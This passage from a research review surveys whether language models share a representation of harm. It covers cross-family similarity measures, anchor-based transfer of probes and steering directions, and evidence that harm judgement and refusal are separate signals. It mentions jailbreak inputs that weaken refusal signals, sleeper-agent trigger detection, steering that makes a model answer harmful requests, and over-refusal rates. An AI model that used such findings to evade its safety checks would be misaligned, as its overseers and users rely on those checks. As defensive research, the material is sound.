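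*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives firmer evidence of the same pattern, though for moral judgements and in a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B. The main test used 200 pairs of sentences that differ in one or two mild words. In one pair, someone lies to their parents either to protect or to humiliate a younger brother. There were four kinds of pairs, and the words that distinguish the two sentences in a pair almost never appeared in more than one kind. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth.

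Accuracy started at 55%, roughly chance, reached about 82% by step 9,000 and stayed there for the remaining 27,000 steps of the study. A word-count classifier scored 60%. The network therefore learned something early in training, though part of it may be that words like "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" have similar connotations, which a word-count classifier can't represent.

Reblitz-Richardson also found that further training can weaken a representation without lowering a probe's accuracy. Accuracy was 74% or 75% whichever of three sets of text was used for the extra training. But in the model trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", it took less random noise in the activations to make the probe fail. The difference was modest after correcting for the size of the activations.

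### Inheritance and independent convergence

Dolphins and sharks evolved similar body shapes independently, which is evidence that their environment favours that shape. A dolphin's flipper contains the same bones as a human arm because dolphins and people share an ancestor, so this similarity is not evidence that the environment favours a particular shape.

The harm directions in Tsatsos's study resemble each other because they were inherited. Each successor started with its base model's weights, so a direction, even one for a superficial cue, could survive just because the new training didn't disturb it. The study covers twelve models but only four starting points, three of them from the same company. Even a close match between the distilled Llama and Qwen models would be hard to interpret, because both learned from R1's examples.

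Researchers trace a model's ancestry by checking how similar its representations are to those of the model it may have been trained from. *REEF* (2024) compared how models arrange the same inputs and found an average similarity of 0.993 between corresponding layers of Llama-2-7B and its descendants, but low similarity between unrelated models. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that the measure behind these figures can be much too high when there are many dimensions and few samples.

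*TokenPrint* (2026) uses a different fingerprint based on overlapping sets of tokens, and it includes one of the model families Tsatsos studied. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B had a similarity of 0.81. The distilled version scored 0.57 to 0.58 against Qwen2.5 models, and unrelated models averaged 0.22. Tsatsos also found a larger change in that family from distillation (a 30.5° rotation) than from instruction tuning (17°).

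Tsatsos also cites an Anthropic study of "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. A direction that detected the trigger worked across sleeper agents built from the same base model but not across different base models. We would expect this result if the sleeper agents inherited the direction from their base model. But the result doesn't rule out a shared concept, because separately trained networks could encode the same concept in different coordinates.

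Models can also resemble each other without being derived from the same model. In *TokenPrint*, Pythia models of different sizes, trained separately on identical data, had similarities of up to 0.51. That is not far below the figure for the distilled Qwen model and its relatives, although the fingerprint measures general similarity rather than harm in particular.

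## Comparing representations across model families

Models from different families do not inherit weights from one another, so a close match between their representations would be better evidence of convergence than a match between a base model and its successors. Such a match is also harder to measure, because activations from different families can differ in length (the model's width) and in scale. Even when two models have the same width, the first number in one model's activations has no particular connection with the first number in the other's.

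### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known claim of convergence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks with different goals and training data are converging on one statistical model of reality. In Plato's allegory of the cave, prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. In the paper's analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and capable networks learn to represent the world behind them. The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's claim that many learners find the same summaries, but it covers the whole arrangement of a network's activations, not individual concepts.

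Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work for all of them, so general-purpose networks can differ less. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions over complex ones that fit the data equally well.

Their main experiment compared networks trained on different kinds of data. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, then measured how similarly each pair of models arranged the same items. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely it matched the vision models. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that this is stronger evidence than a match between models trained on the same data, because those models might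 match only because they picked up the same quirks of their dataset.

Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has advised three of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He pointed out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, and that most data does not translate so easily. Huh and colleagues accept that it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". A similar limit applies to harm, because a photograph can show an injury but rarely shows what someone intended or whether they had the authority to act.

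### Neighbour overlap and CKA

Researchers commonly use two measures for this comparison. Both test whether two networks arrange the same inputs in the same way, rather than comparing their activations directly.

Neighbour overlap is the average share of an input's nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. In each network, the nearest neighbours are the k inputs whose activations are most similar to that input's.

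Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Within each network, the researcher subtracts the average activation from each input's activation, then takes the dot product of every pair of the results, which gives a table of similarities. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long list. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall scale.

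The measures can disagree badly. In this invented example, each activation is a single number:

| Request about | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread | −7 | −1 |
| Cake | −5 | 1 |
| Bombs | −1 | −7 |
| Guns | 1 | −5 |
| Arsenic | 5 | 5 |
| Cyanide | 7 | 7 |

In both networks, bread is closest to cake, bombs to guns and arsenic to cyanide, so the neighbour overlap for k = 1 is perfect. CKA is only 0.27. (With one number per activation, it equals the squared correlation between the columns, which is (78/150)².)

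Two networks can have the same neighbours without having a harm direction in common. In network A, a threshold at −3 separates baking from weapons and poisons. In network B, baking lies between the weapons and the poisons, so no single threshold separates it from both.

### How a model's size inflates its similarity

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on such measures for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is width. If a researcher pairs each caption with the wrong picture, CKA stays above zero by an amount that grows with the number of directions in which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs, this chance score averages about 0.05 if both networks' activations vary evenly over 50 directions, and about 0.39 if they vary evenly over 400. The chance level for neighbour overlap does not depend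 on width, and is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which makes a chance match more likely in deeper models. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 60 layers each have 3,600.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by calibration. They shuffled the inputs many times, repeated the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers, and found the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is

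(raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the raw score is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

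*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why different networks place the same inputs close together. It treats each activation as a sum of directions, one for each attribute of the input. Requests about grenades and pipe bombs share attributes such as "weapon" and "explosive", so any network that encodes those attributes will place the two requests close together. But networks may weight the attributes differently, so the distance between the requests can vary from one network to another.

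Even the agreement about neighbours is modest. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, the overlap between vision and language models reached only 0.16, meaning that two models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours on average. Chance would give only 0.1 shared neighbours. The researchers left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

### A dispute about the best-matching layers

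In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibration itself may have removed the growth in CKA. Suppose two models match best in their middle layers, with a raw score of 0.50 where chance would give 0.10. Another pair of layers varies in so many directions that its chance score is 0.40. Calibrating the best match over all layers sets τ near 0.40, which leaves a score of 0.17. Calibrating the middle layers alone would leave 0.44. If larger models have more of these high-dimensional layers, their calibrated scores can fall even while their real similarity rises.

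Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the best match |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. But when the researchers fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

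Their evidence has weak points too. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which they had not expected, so the order of the steps cannot be the whole explanation. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. The results, including those for neighbour overlap, also depend on how the researcher prepares the activations. In the middle layer of BLOOMZ, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with Huh and colleagues' preparation, which clips extreme values, but −1.00 and −0.92 without clipping.

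Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. The median overlap between vision and language models, measured with ten neighbours, fell from 0.091 for 256 images to 0.0085 for 16,384. In a larger collection, the ten nearest neighbours are more alike, so matching them requires finer distinctions. The overlap between copies of one Pythia model trained from different random starting points hardly changed as the number of inputs grew. Language models with the same design and data evidently share fine distinctions that vision and language models do not share with each other.

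*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. The researchers linked all the inputs by the shortest possible network and found that, even after calibration, more capable models shared more of these links. But on the pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

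### Untrained networks are similar too

Networks can have similar representations without any training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models from eight families. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models, whose weights are random. Neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592).

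An untrained network has learned nothing from data, so any similarity between it and another network must come from their shared design and the inputs. Prompts that share words probably still have similar activations after passing through random layers, which is consistent with the high scores of harm directions from the untrained OLMo network.

Untrained networks may group prompts by wording and trained ones by content, and CKA does not distinguish the two, so the comparison does not show that training makes models share less meaning. The size of the gap between trained and untrained models is also uncertain, because Usama and Chang report CKA values of 0.83 to 0.90 for the trained models in another analysis of the same problems. Still, a raw CKA of 0.8 between two trained models is not evidence of a shared representation of reality without the same measurement on untrained ones.

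They also looked for shared information about whether a model would answer correctly. A probe trained on one model predicted another's success with 66% accuracy, barely above the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the probe's directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers.

### Common coordinates from 300 prompts

A single similarity score combines thousands of features, so we can't tell from it whether harm is among the features that match. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) instead compared particular directions across five instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B.

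They studied ten contrasts, which they call axes. The axis labelled "refusal" is a mean-difference harm direction like Llorente-Saguer's. They computed it from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in the WildJailbreak collection, without regard to whether the model refused them.

To compare directions from models of different widths, Kim and Han used 300 fixed prompts, called anchors, as landmarks:

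1. They gave every model the same anchors and recorded the activation at the last token in one layer.
2. Within each model, they subtracted the average anchor activation from each anchor's activation and scaled the result to length one.
3. They took the cosine between the model's harm direction and each anchor. This gives 300 numbers for every model, whatever its width, and shows which anchors the direction points towards.
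4. They averaged these lists over several source models.
5. In a model they had left out, they multiplied each anchor's activation by its number in the averaged list and added up the results. The sum is a direction in that model's own activation space, and finding it takes no labelled harmful or harmless prompts from the new model.

In an invented example with four anchors, network A has two numbers per activation and network B has three. The harm direction in A is (0.8, 0.6).

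| Anchor | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cosine with A's harm direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | (1, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Bread | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −0.8 |
| Insult | (0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| Compliment | (0, −1) | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.6 |

Multiplying B's activations by the last column and adding the results gives (1.2, 0.96, 1.28), which becomes (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) when scaled to length one. In B, this direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the bomb anchor and 0.6 with the insult anchor, the same values that A's direction has in A.

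The recovery is exact because both networks arrange the anchors identically and the anchors vary equally in each direction. Neither is true in real models, so the sum exaggerates the directions along which the anchors vary most, and the result depends on which anchors are chosen. Of the 300 anchors, 80 came from safety tests such as HarmBench and XSTest, and another 40 from collections used to study toxic language. The difference between harmful and harmless text is probably one of the main ways these anchors vary, so the method is biased towards directions that resemble it.

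Kim and Han use the reconstructed direction for steering. For detection, they convert each prompt's activation into 300 coordinates in the same way and train probes on those. Sadeghi and Becker also handle steering and detection differently. They map a steering direction from model A into model B's space, but to use A's probe on B, they map B's activations into A's space and score them there.

### Four similar families and one exception

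The average cosine between two models' directions in the common coordinates, across all ten axes, was 0.79 for pairs among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.19 for pairs of Gemma with one of those four. The table gives averages for five of the axes.

| Axis | Contrast | Among the four | With Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Maths problems and questions on other subjects | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | Harmful and harmless requests | 0.91 | 0.27 |
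| Toxicity | Toxic comments and news | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Sentiment | Positive and negative reviews | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Science | Hard science questions and questions on other subjects | 0.57 | −0.08 |

The harm direction is among the most consistent of the ten, but these cosines are hard to interpret without a baseline. If the anchors vary mainly along a few directions, their 300 coordinates are far from independent, and even unrelated directions could have a large positive or negative cosine. Kim and Han do not report the cosines for shuffled anchors. They also chose each model's layer to maximize the directions' similarity across families, which inflates the result in the way that Gröger and colleagues describe.

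Chance is still unlikely to explain all of the similarity. The four similar families form six pairs of models, and all 60 cosines across the ten axes are positive. Unrelated directions would give about as many negative values as positive ones.

Gemma could be an exception because it represents these contrasts differently or because the method compares it badly. Sadeghi and Becker found that some of Gemma's activations vary on an enormous scale. A few very large numbers can dominate every cosine. The transfer of probes supports the second explanation. When Kim and Han applied probes trained only on Gemma's coordinates to Mistral, they reached a mean AUROC of 0.922 over the ten axes, compared with 0.938 to 0.951 for probes from each of the other three models. Gemma seems to contain much of the same information in a form that anchor cosines handle poorly. However, probes from the other four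 families averaged only 0.74 on Gemma. Gemma also stood out in Llorente-Saguer's study, where instruction tuning rotated Gemma-3's harm direction by 73°.

### Detection and steering in an unseen model

In each detection test, Kim and Han trained probes on four models and applied them to the fifth. On the refusal axis, the AUROC averaged 0.95 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi as the unseen model, and was 0.80 for Gemma. These test prompts were new but came from WildJailbreak, like the training prompts.

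For the four similar families, the same probes had average AUROCs of 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench, two other prompt collections. The XSTest result is encouraging because many of its harmful and harmless prompts closely match. Kim and Han attribute the lower JailbreakBench score partly to borderline harmless prompts, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. But the score is also within the range that Schwarz found for matched pairs using directions from a single model, so the families may share a representation of dangerous topics more than one of harm.

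A further test measured how often the probes could identify which of the ten axes a prompt came from. They were right 83% of the time for the four similar families, against 10% for guessing. However, most of the axes come from different benchmarks, so a probe can do well by detecting which benchmark a prompt came from, as Fomin's classifier did.

To steer Mistral, Kim and Han built the harm direction from the other four families and added it to Mistral's activations at strengths from −5 to 5. The "refusal rate" they report is the share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated safe, so a helpful answer to a harmless question counts as a refusal.

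| Prompts | Strength −5 | No steering | Strength 5 | Total shift | Shift with Mistral's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 64% | 81% | 86% | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| JailbreakBench | 22% | 33% | 65% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| XSTest | 54% | 86% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.55 |

The largest shift, 0.46, is the difference between steering strongly one way and steering strongly the other. Compared with no steering, the rise on XSTest is only 14 percentage points. The borrowed direction still had most of the effect of Mistral's own direction, although no labelled prompts had been run through Mistral.

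Strong steering can also damage a model, and a garbled answer will usually count as safe. At strength 5, a random direction cut Mistral's accuracy on maths problems from 64% to 14%. On JailbreakBench, the random direction raised the share of safe answers by 7 points at strength −5 and by 14 at strength 5, so part of the rise from 33% to 65% may have little to do with harm. The results at −5 are better evidence, because the borrowed direction made Mistral give more unsafe answers on all three collections, which random damage is unlikely to do.

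The random control was a single direction, which may not be enough. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports transferring directions between four model families that had learned to misbehave. Six of the 12 transfers reduced the misbehaviour substantially, but none passed the tests meant to show that the effect was specific to the transferred direction. The receiving models may have been sensitive to any disturbance in that part of their activation space. To rule this out for harm, researchers could steer Mistral with borrowed directions for other axes, or with the harm direction's 300 coordinates in shuffled order.

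### Shared text, shared tests and shared safety training

The agreement among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi could have several causes besides a natural concept of harm. The most obvious is that they learned from much the same text. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) note that Llama and Phi, among others, learned from parts of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers and pairs of small language models, varying how many examples or tasks each pair shared. In nearly every setting, pairs that shared more data or more tasks had more similar representations, and sharing both had the strongest effect.

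Models trained on the same text would share a harm direction even if it captured only what people on the web tend to condemn. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models match text-embedding models more closely on common words than on rare ones, and attribute the difference to the amount of training data. People write a great deal about bombs and poison, so models may agree about those but disagree about unfamiliar kinds of harm.

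The tests also overlap, because researchers draw their harmful prompts from a few public collections, which may also be in the models' training data. A high cosine may also reflect little more than format. The maths directions matched even better than the harm directions did, but they contrast one collection of word problems with another of exam questions. Format probably explains less of the harm result, because both kinds of request came from WildJailbreak.

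All five of Kim and Han's models were also instruction-tuned, and developers tend to train models to decline similar requests. Llorente-Saguer and Tsatsos both detected harmful requests in base models, so this training is unlikely to create the whole signal. It could still make different families' directions more similar, and Kim and Han did not test base models. Huh and colleagues raise a broader version of this concern, that AI systems may converge because their developers share the goal of imitating human reasoning.

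A high similarity score also doesn't establish what the shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. If a signal responds to harmful requests and also to harmless ones that sound alarming, it could be a faulty representation of harm or an accurate representation of "harmful or alarming". Two networks whose signals respond to the same requests in the same way will match perfectly under either interpretation.

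Some of these explanations would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could repeat the anchor comparison with base models, with anchors unrelated to safety, and with harmful and harmless requests matched for topic and wording. It would be harder to distinguish a natural concept from a pattern in web text, because that would require capable models trained on texts that barely overlap, such as texts from different languages or historical periods. If these models' harm directions still matched on new kinds of harm, shared training text would be a much weaker explanation.

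## A model's judgement of harm and its decision to refuse

Kim and Han labelled the harm direction they compared across model families "refusal". Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts will usually also separate refusals from answers. The agreement between families could therefore partly reflect a shared tendency to refuse.

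### How one direction came to stand for both

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that the strength of one direction in a model's activations controls refusal in each of 13 chat models from five families. They computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, then kept the direction that best controlled refusals.

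Researchers compute this direction in the same way as harm directions, so it was natural to read it as a concept of harm. The models' stated reasons for refusing also sounded like judgements of harm, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that has started a reply with "I am unable to" will probably continue with the reasons that usually follow those words, whatever its activations contain about the request. For example, when Arditi and colleagues added the direction to Gemma 7B's activations, the model declined to list the health benefits of yoga and warned that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

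Arditi and colleagues chose the name "refusal direction" to describe an effect, and wrote that the direction might represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning. *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger*, a forum post, illustrates the risk of inferring meaning from such a name. It built a similarly named direction in each of nine models from pairs of phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", then scored sentences that were either commands or statements and either harmful or neutral. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement explained far more of the variation in scores than whether it was harmful or neutral (partial η², a measure of how much variation a factor accounts for, was 0.64 against 0.08). The method differs from Arditi and colleagues', so the result doesn't carry over to their direction.

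### Reading a prompt in two places

Models nearly always refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't show whether a model's judgement of harm is separate from its decision to refuse. The informative prompts are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds for three chat models, Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

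They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes a little later because chat software adds formatting after the user's message to mark where it ends. Each token's activation can depend on all the tokens before it, so the model has processed the full request by both points.

Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of activations at each token, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to, both when it answered a harmful request and when it refused a harmless one.

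| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |
| Harmless request, refused | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |

At the last token of the request, the activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also tested the other formatting tokens and the tokens just before the end of the request. The request's last token was the only position where, in all three models, the activations for both kinds of mistake (refusing harmless requests and accepting harmful ones) grouped by harmfulness.

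Information about harm may still be present at the end of the prompt. Suppose a network represents each token with two numbers, the first tracking harm and the second tracking refusal. At the end of the request, refused harmful prompts average (4, 1) and answered harmless ones average (0, 0). A harmful request that the model will answer is at (4, 0), which is 1 from the first average and 4 from the second. At the end of the prompt, the averages are (1, 4) and (0, 0), and the same request is at (1, 0), which is 4 from the first and 1 from the second. The request has moved to the harmless cluster, but its first number still marks it as harmful. The clusters show which property varies most at a token, and a probe might still detect the other property there.

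A detector that reads the end of the prompt may therefore be detecting that the model is about to refuse. In the four instruction-tuned models where Llorente-Saguer compared readings, the best reading used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt. Part of its advantage could come from detecting refusal, since refusal would coincide with harm on most of the test prompts.

Clusters also depend on what else varies among the prompts. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, gave Llama-3.1-8B harmless tasks, such as translation and sentiment analysis, on text that sometimes sounded dangerous. They also read the final token, but the wrongly refused prompts stayed among the answered prompts for the same task. This appears to contradict the lower right-hand entry in the table, but the likely reason is that their prompts differed so much by task. On a scale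 from −1 to 1 for how cleanly groups separate, the tasks scored 0.45, while refused and answered prompts within a task scored only 0.17. The shift that accompanied a wrongful refusal also varied by task, and its cosine with the direction for refusing harmful requests averaged just 0.41.

### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues noted another possible explanation for their result. The model might misjudge some requests, so that the later activations still reflect its judgement of harm, but that judgement is wrong. They needed an experiment in which a judgement of harm and a tendency to refuse would produce different responses.

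Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering could not separate the judgement of harm from the decision to refuse. The two directions had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2 (an angle of roughly 84°), but this is weak evidence that they represent different things, because Llorente-Saguer's two readings of a single layer gave directions 73° apart for the same label. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) also showed that perpendicular directions can still affect each other when a researcher intervenes on one of them.

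In the reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A word of agreement now meant that the request was harmful, and a word that usually belongs to refusals meant that it was harmless. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No steering | Steering along the harm direction | Adding the refusal direction |
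|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Adding the harm direction changed the answer about the cake, while adding the refusal direction usually did not change answers about harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes the model's assessment of a request and that the refusal direction mostly triggers words of refusal.

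The first half of that conclusion has good support, because the harm direction led the model to apologize when it was answering requests and to say "Certainly" when it was answering the question about harm. A direction that only promoted a fixed set of words could not easily have both effects.

The second half is less secure. The model's answer about the cake stayed at "No", which seems to show that it still assessed the request as harmless, but the refusal direction produced "No" for the bomb as well. The direction may push the model towards "No" whatever the request, in which case the answer is not evidence of the model's assessment. The bomb result does rule out the possibility that the refusal direction represents harm, because a direction that did would have kept the answer at "Certainly".

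A reader of Zhao and colleagues' forum post argued that a model answering "No" to a question has not refused anything. Zhao and colleagues replied that they meant "refusal" in the shallow sense of producing words associated with declining, and that the results would probably be mixed without the two prescribed answers. Using neutral answers, such as "A" for harmful and "B" for harmless, and swapping them in half of the trials would remove most of the ambiguity.

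The test also leaves open whether the two directions differ because of what they represent or because they come from different tokens. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) partly addressed this by computing harm and refusal directions both from prompts and from the first 32 tokens of the models' answers. To compute the refusal direction from answers, they compared refusals with harmful answers to the same kind of prompt, so the topic could not explain the difference. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two harm directions were similar to each other, as were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular. In a middle layer, all four were closely aligned. They found the same structure in five model families, which suggests that the harm and refusal directions are distinct, but only at some depths.

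### Recognising harm and answering anyway

If the two signals are separate, a detector could read the harm signal even when the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by which cluster the activation at its last token is closer to. They tested it on persuasively worded harmful requests that the model had answered. Using Qwen2's activations, it classified 75% of these requests correctly, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3.

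Every prompt in that group was harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The comparison therefore has to include the other groups, where Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models wrongly refused. Llama Guard 3 had done much better on the plainly worded prompts in Llorente-Saguer's comparison. The 75% figure is more interesting because it means that in three quarters of these cases, the model's activations still placed the request with the harmful ones, even though the model went on to give a harmful answer.

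Later processing can also stop a recognised harm from affecting the answer. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, compute a refusal in earlier layers and express it in later ones. They also found that this expression depends on the model's persona, the character it presents in conversation.

Zhao and colleagues report that harm directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do. This is consistent with several kinds of judgement feeding into one common response. Evidence from other languages is also consistent with this. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) report that the refusal direction carries over widely, though not evenly,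 while harmful and harmless prompts separate less well outside English.

The common refusal response has some internal structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models should decline or often do decline. Some prompts were harmful, some lacked necessary information, and some asked for things a language model cannot do. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet adding any one of these directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model decline, for example by citing a policy or by asking for more details.

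### What steering can show

In these experiments, adding one vector is enough to make a model classify baking a cake as harmful. This shows that the model's judgement depends on the signal that the vector changes. It doesn't show that the model's concept of harm is flimsy, because changing any signal that a model relies on will change its answer. Similarly, feeding a false voltage into a thermostat can switch off the heating in a freezing room, even if the thermostat's sensor measures the temperature accurately.

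Steering measures how a model's answer depends on its harm score, but not how the score depends on the prompt. Imagine two networks in which harmless requests score 2 on average and harmful ones 8, and each network answers "Certainly" to the question about harm when the score is above 5. Rewording a harmless request moves its score by at most 1 in the first network, but by as much as 4 in the second. Adding 6 to the score of a typical harmless request changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly" in both networks. Without steering, only the second will call some harmless requests harmful, because rewording can raise a score from 2 to 6.

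To distinguish the two, the researcher would have to compare the smallest shift that changes the answer with the shifts from ordinary rewording, translation and added context. The harmless rewrites that many probes misclassified would be suitable prompts, but the researcher would have to measure the signal the model uses, which may differ from a probe's score.

Steering is therefore good evidence that a model uses a signal, but weak evidence about how robust that signal is. It also doesn't identify precisely which signal the model uses, as Joad and colleagues' directions again illustrate. Pruning tests dependence by removing some of a model's parameters, rather than by pushing activations to values that no prompt would produce.

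### When inputs or training can produce the same shift

The defence of steerable concepts fails if training or a carefully crafted input can shift a model's judgement of harm as far as a single steering vector can, because the judgement then offers little protection. A system that is allowed to act only against attackers would ignore an attack if its harm score were pushed down, and might act against someone harmless if the score were pushed up, as the cake example suggests.

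Inputs crafted to trick a model can affect its judgement of harm as well as its decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that some of these inputs weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal intact. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, other kinds lowered the harm signal before the model began its answer. The signal often recovered once the model started writing, so the activations during a harmful answer resembled those during other harmful answers. For one kind of input, the signal recovered only partly.

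The evidence on training is more encouraging, though incomplete. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful requests had little effect on their internal judgement of harm. This is compatible with the rotation of the harm direction in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, since a rotated direction can still separate harmful requests from harmless ones. However, training a model to comply rewards a change in its response to harm and does not particularly reward misjudging it. Training that rewarded misjudging harm would be a harder test.

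Training can also strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful prompts and answers would activate both directions together. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 43% to 9%, and wrongful refusals on XSTest from 11% to 3.5%. Ordinary training on the same examples reduced the attack success rate to 16% but increased wrongful refusals to 24%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of activating both directions together, because the new method also kept the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones, which probably helped to prevent wrongful refusals.

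The method worked least well on inputs that produced almost no signal along either direction, because it strengthens recognition the model already has. Chua and colleagues also found that someone able to retrain the model could undo the protection. A second check during the answer would catch some harmful requests that a check on the prompt misses, but the two would not be fully independent because the harm directions for prompts and answers were closely aligned. A change to the model that shifted activations along one direction could disable both checks.

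## Whether different kinds of harm share one representation

Most of the harm directions described so far come from mixtures of requests about weapons, fraud, hate speech and other subjects, so each direction could be a blend of separate signals. Researchers have to separate the kinds of harm and compare them to find out whether the network represents them as one category.

### Fifty-five probes in one model

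Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the output of each layer's attention step, which moves information between tokens, as the probes' input instead of the residual stream. Each probe learned to tell ten harmful questions of one kind from ten everyday Alpaca prompts, and its weights served as the direction for that kind of harm.

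Fifty-five unrelated directions would span 55 dimensions, and 55 identical ones would span a single dimension. Real directions are never exactly parallel, so Shah and colleagues computed the effective rank K, the smallest number of dimensions that holds a chosen share τ of the directions' total squared length:

K = smallest m for which (σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

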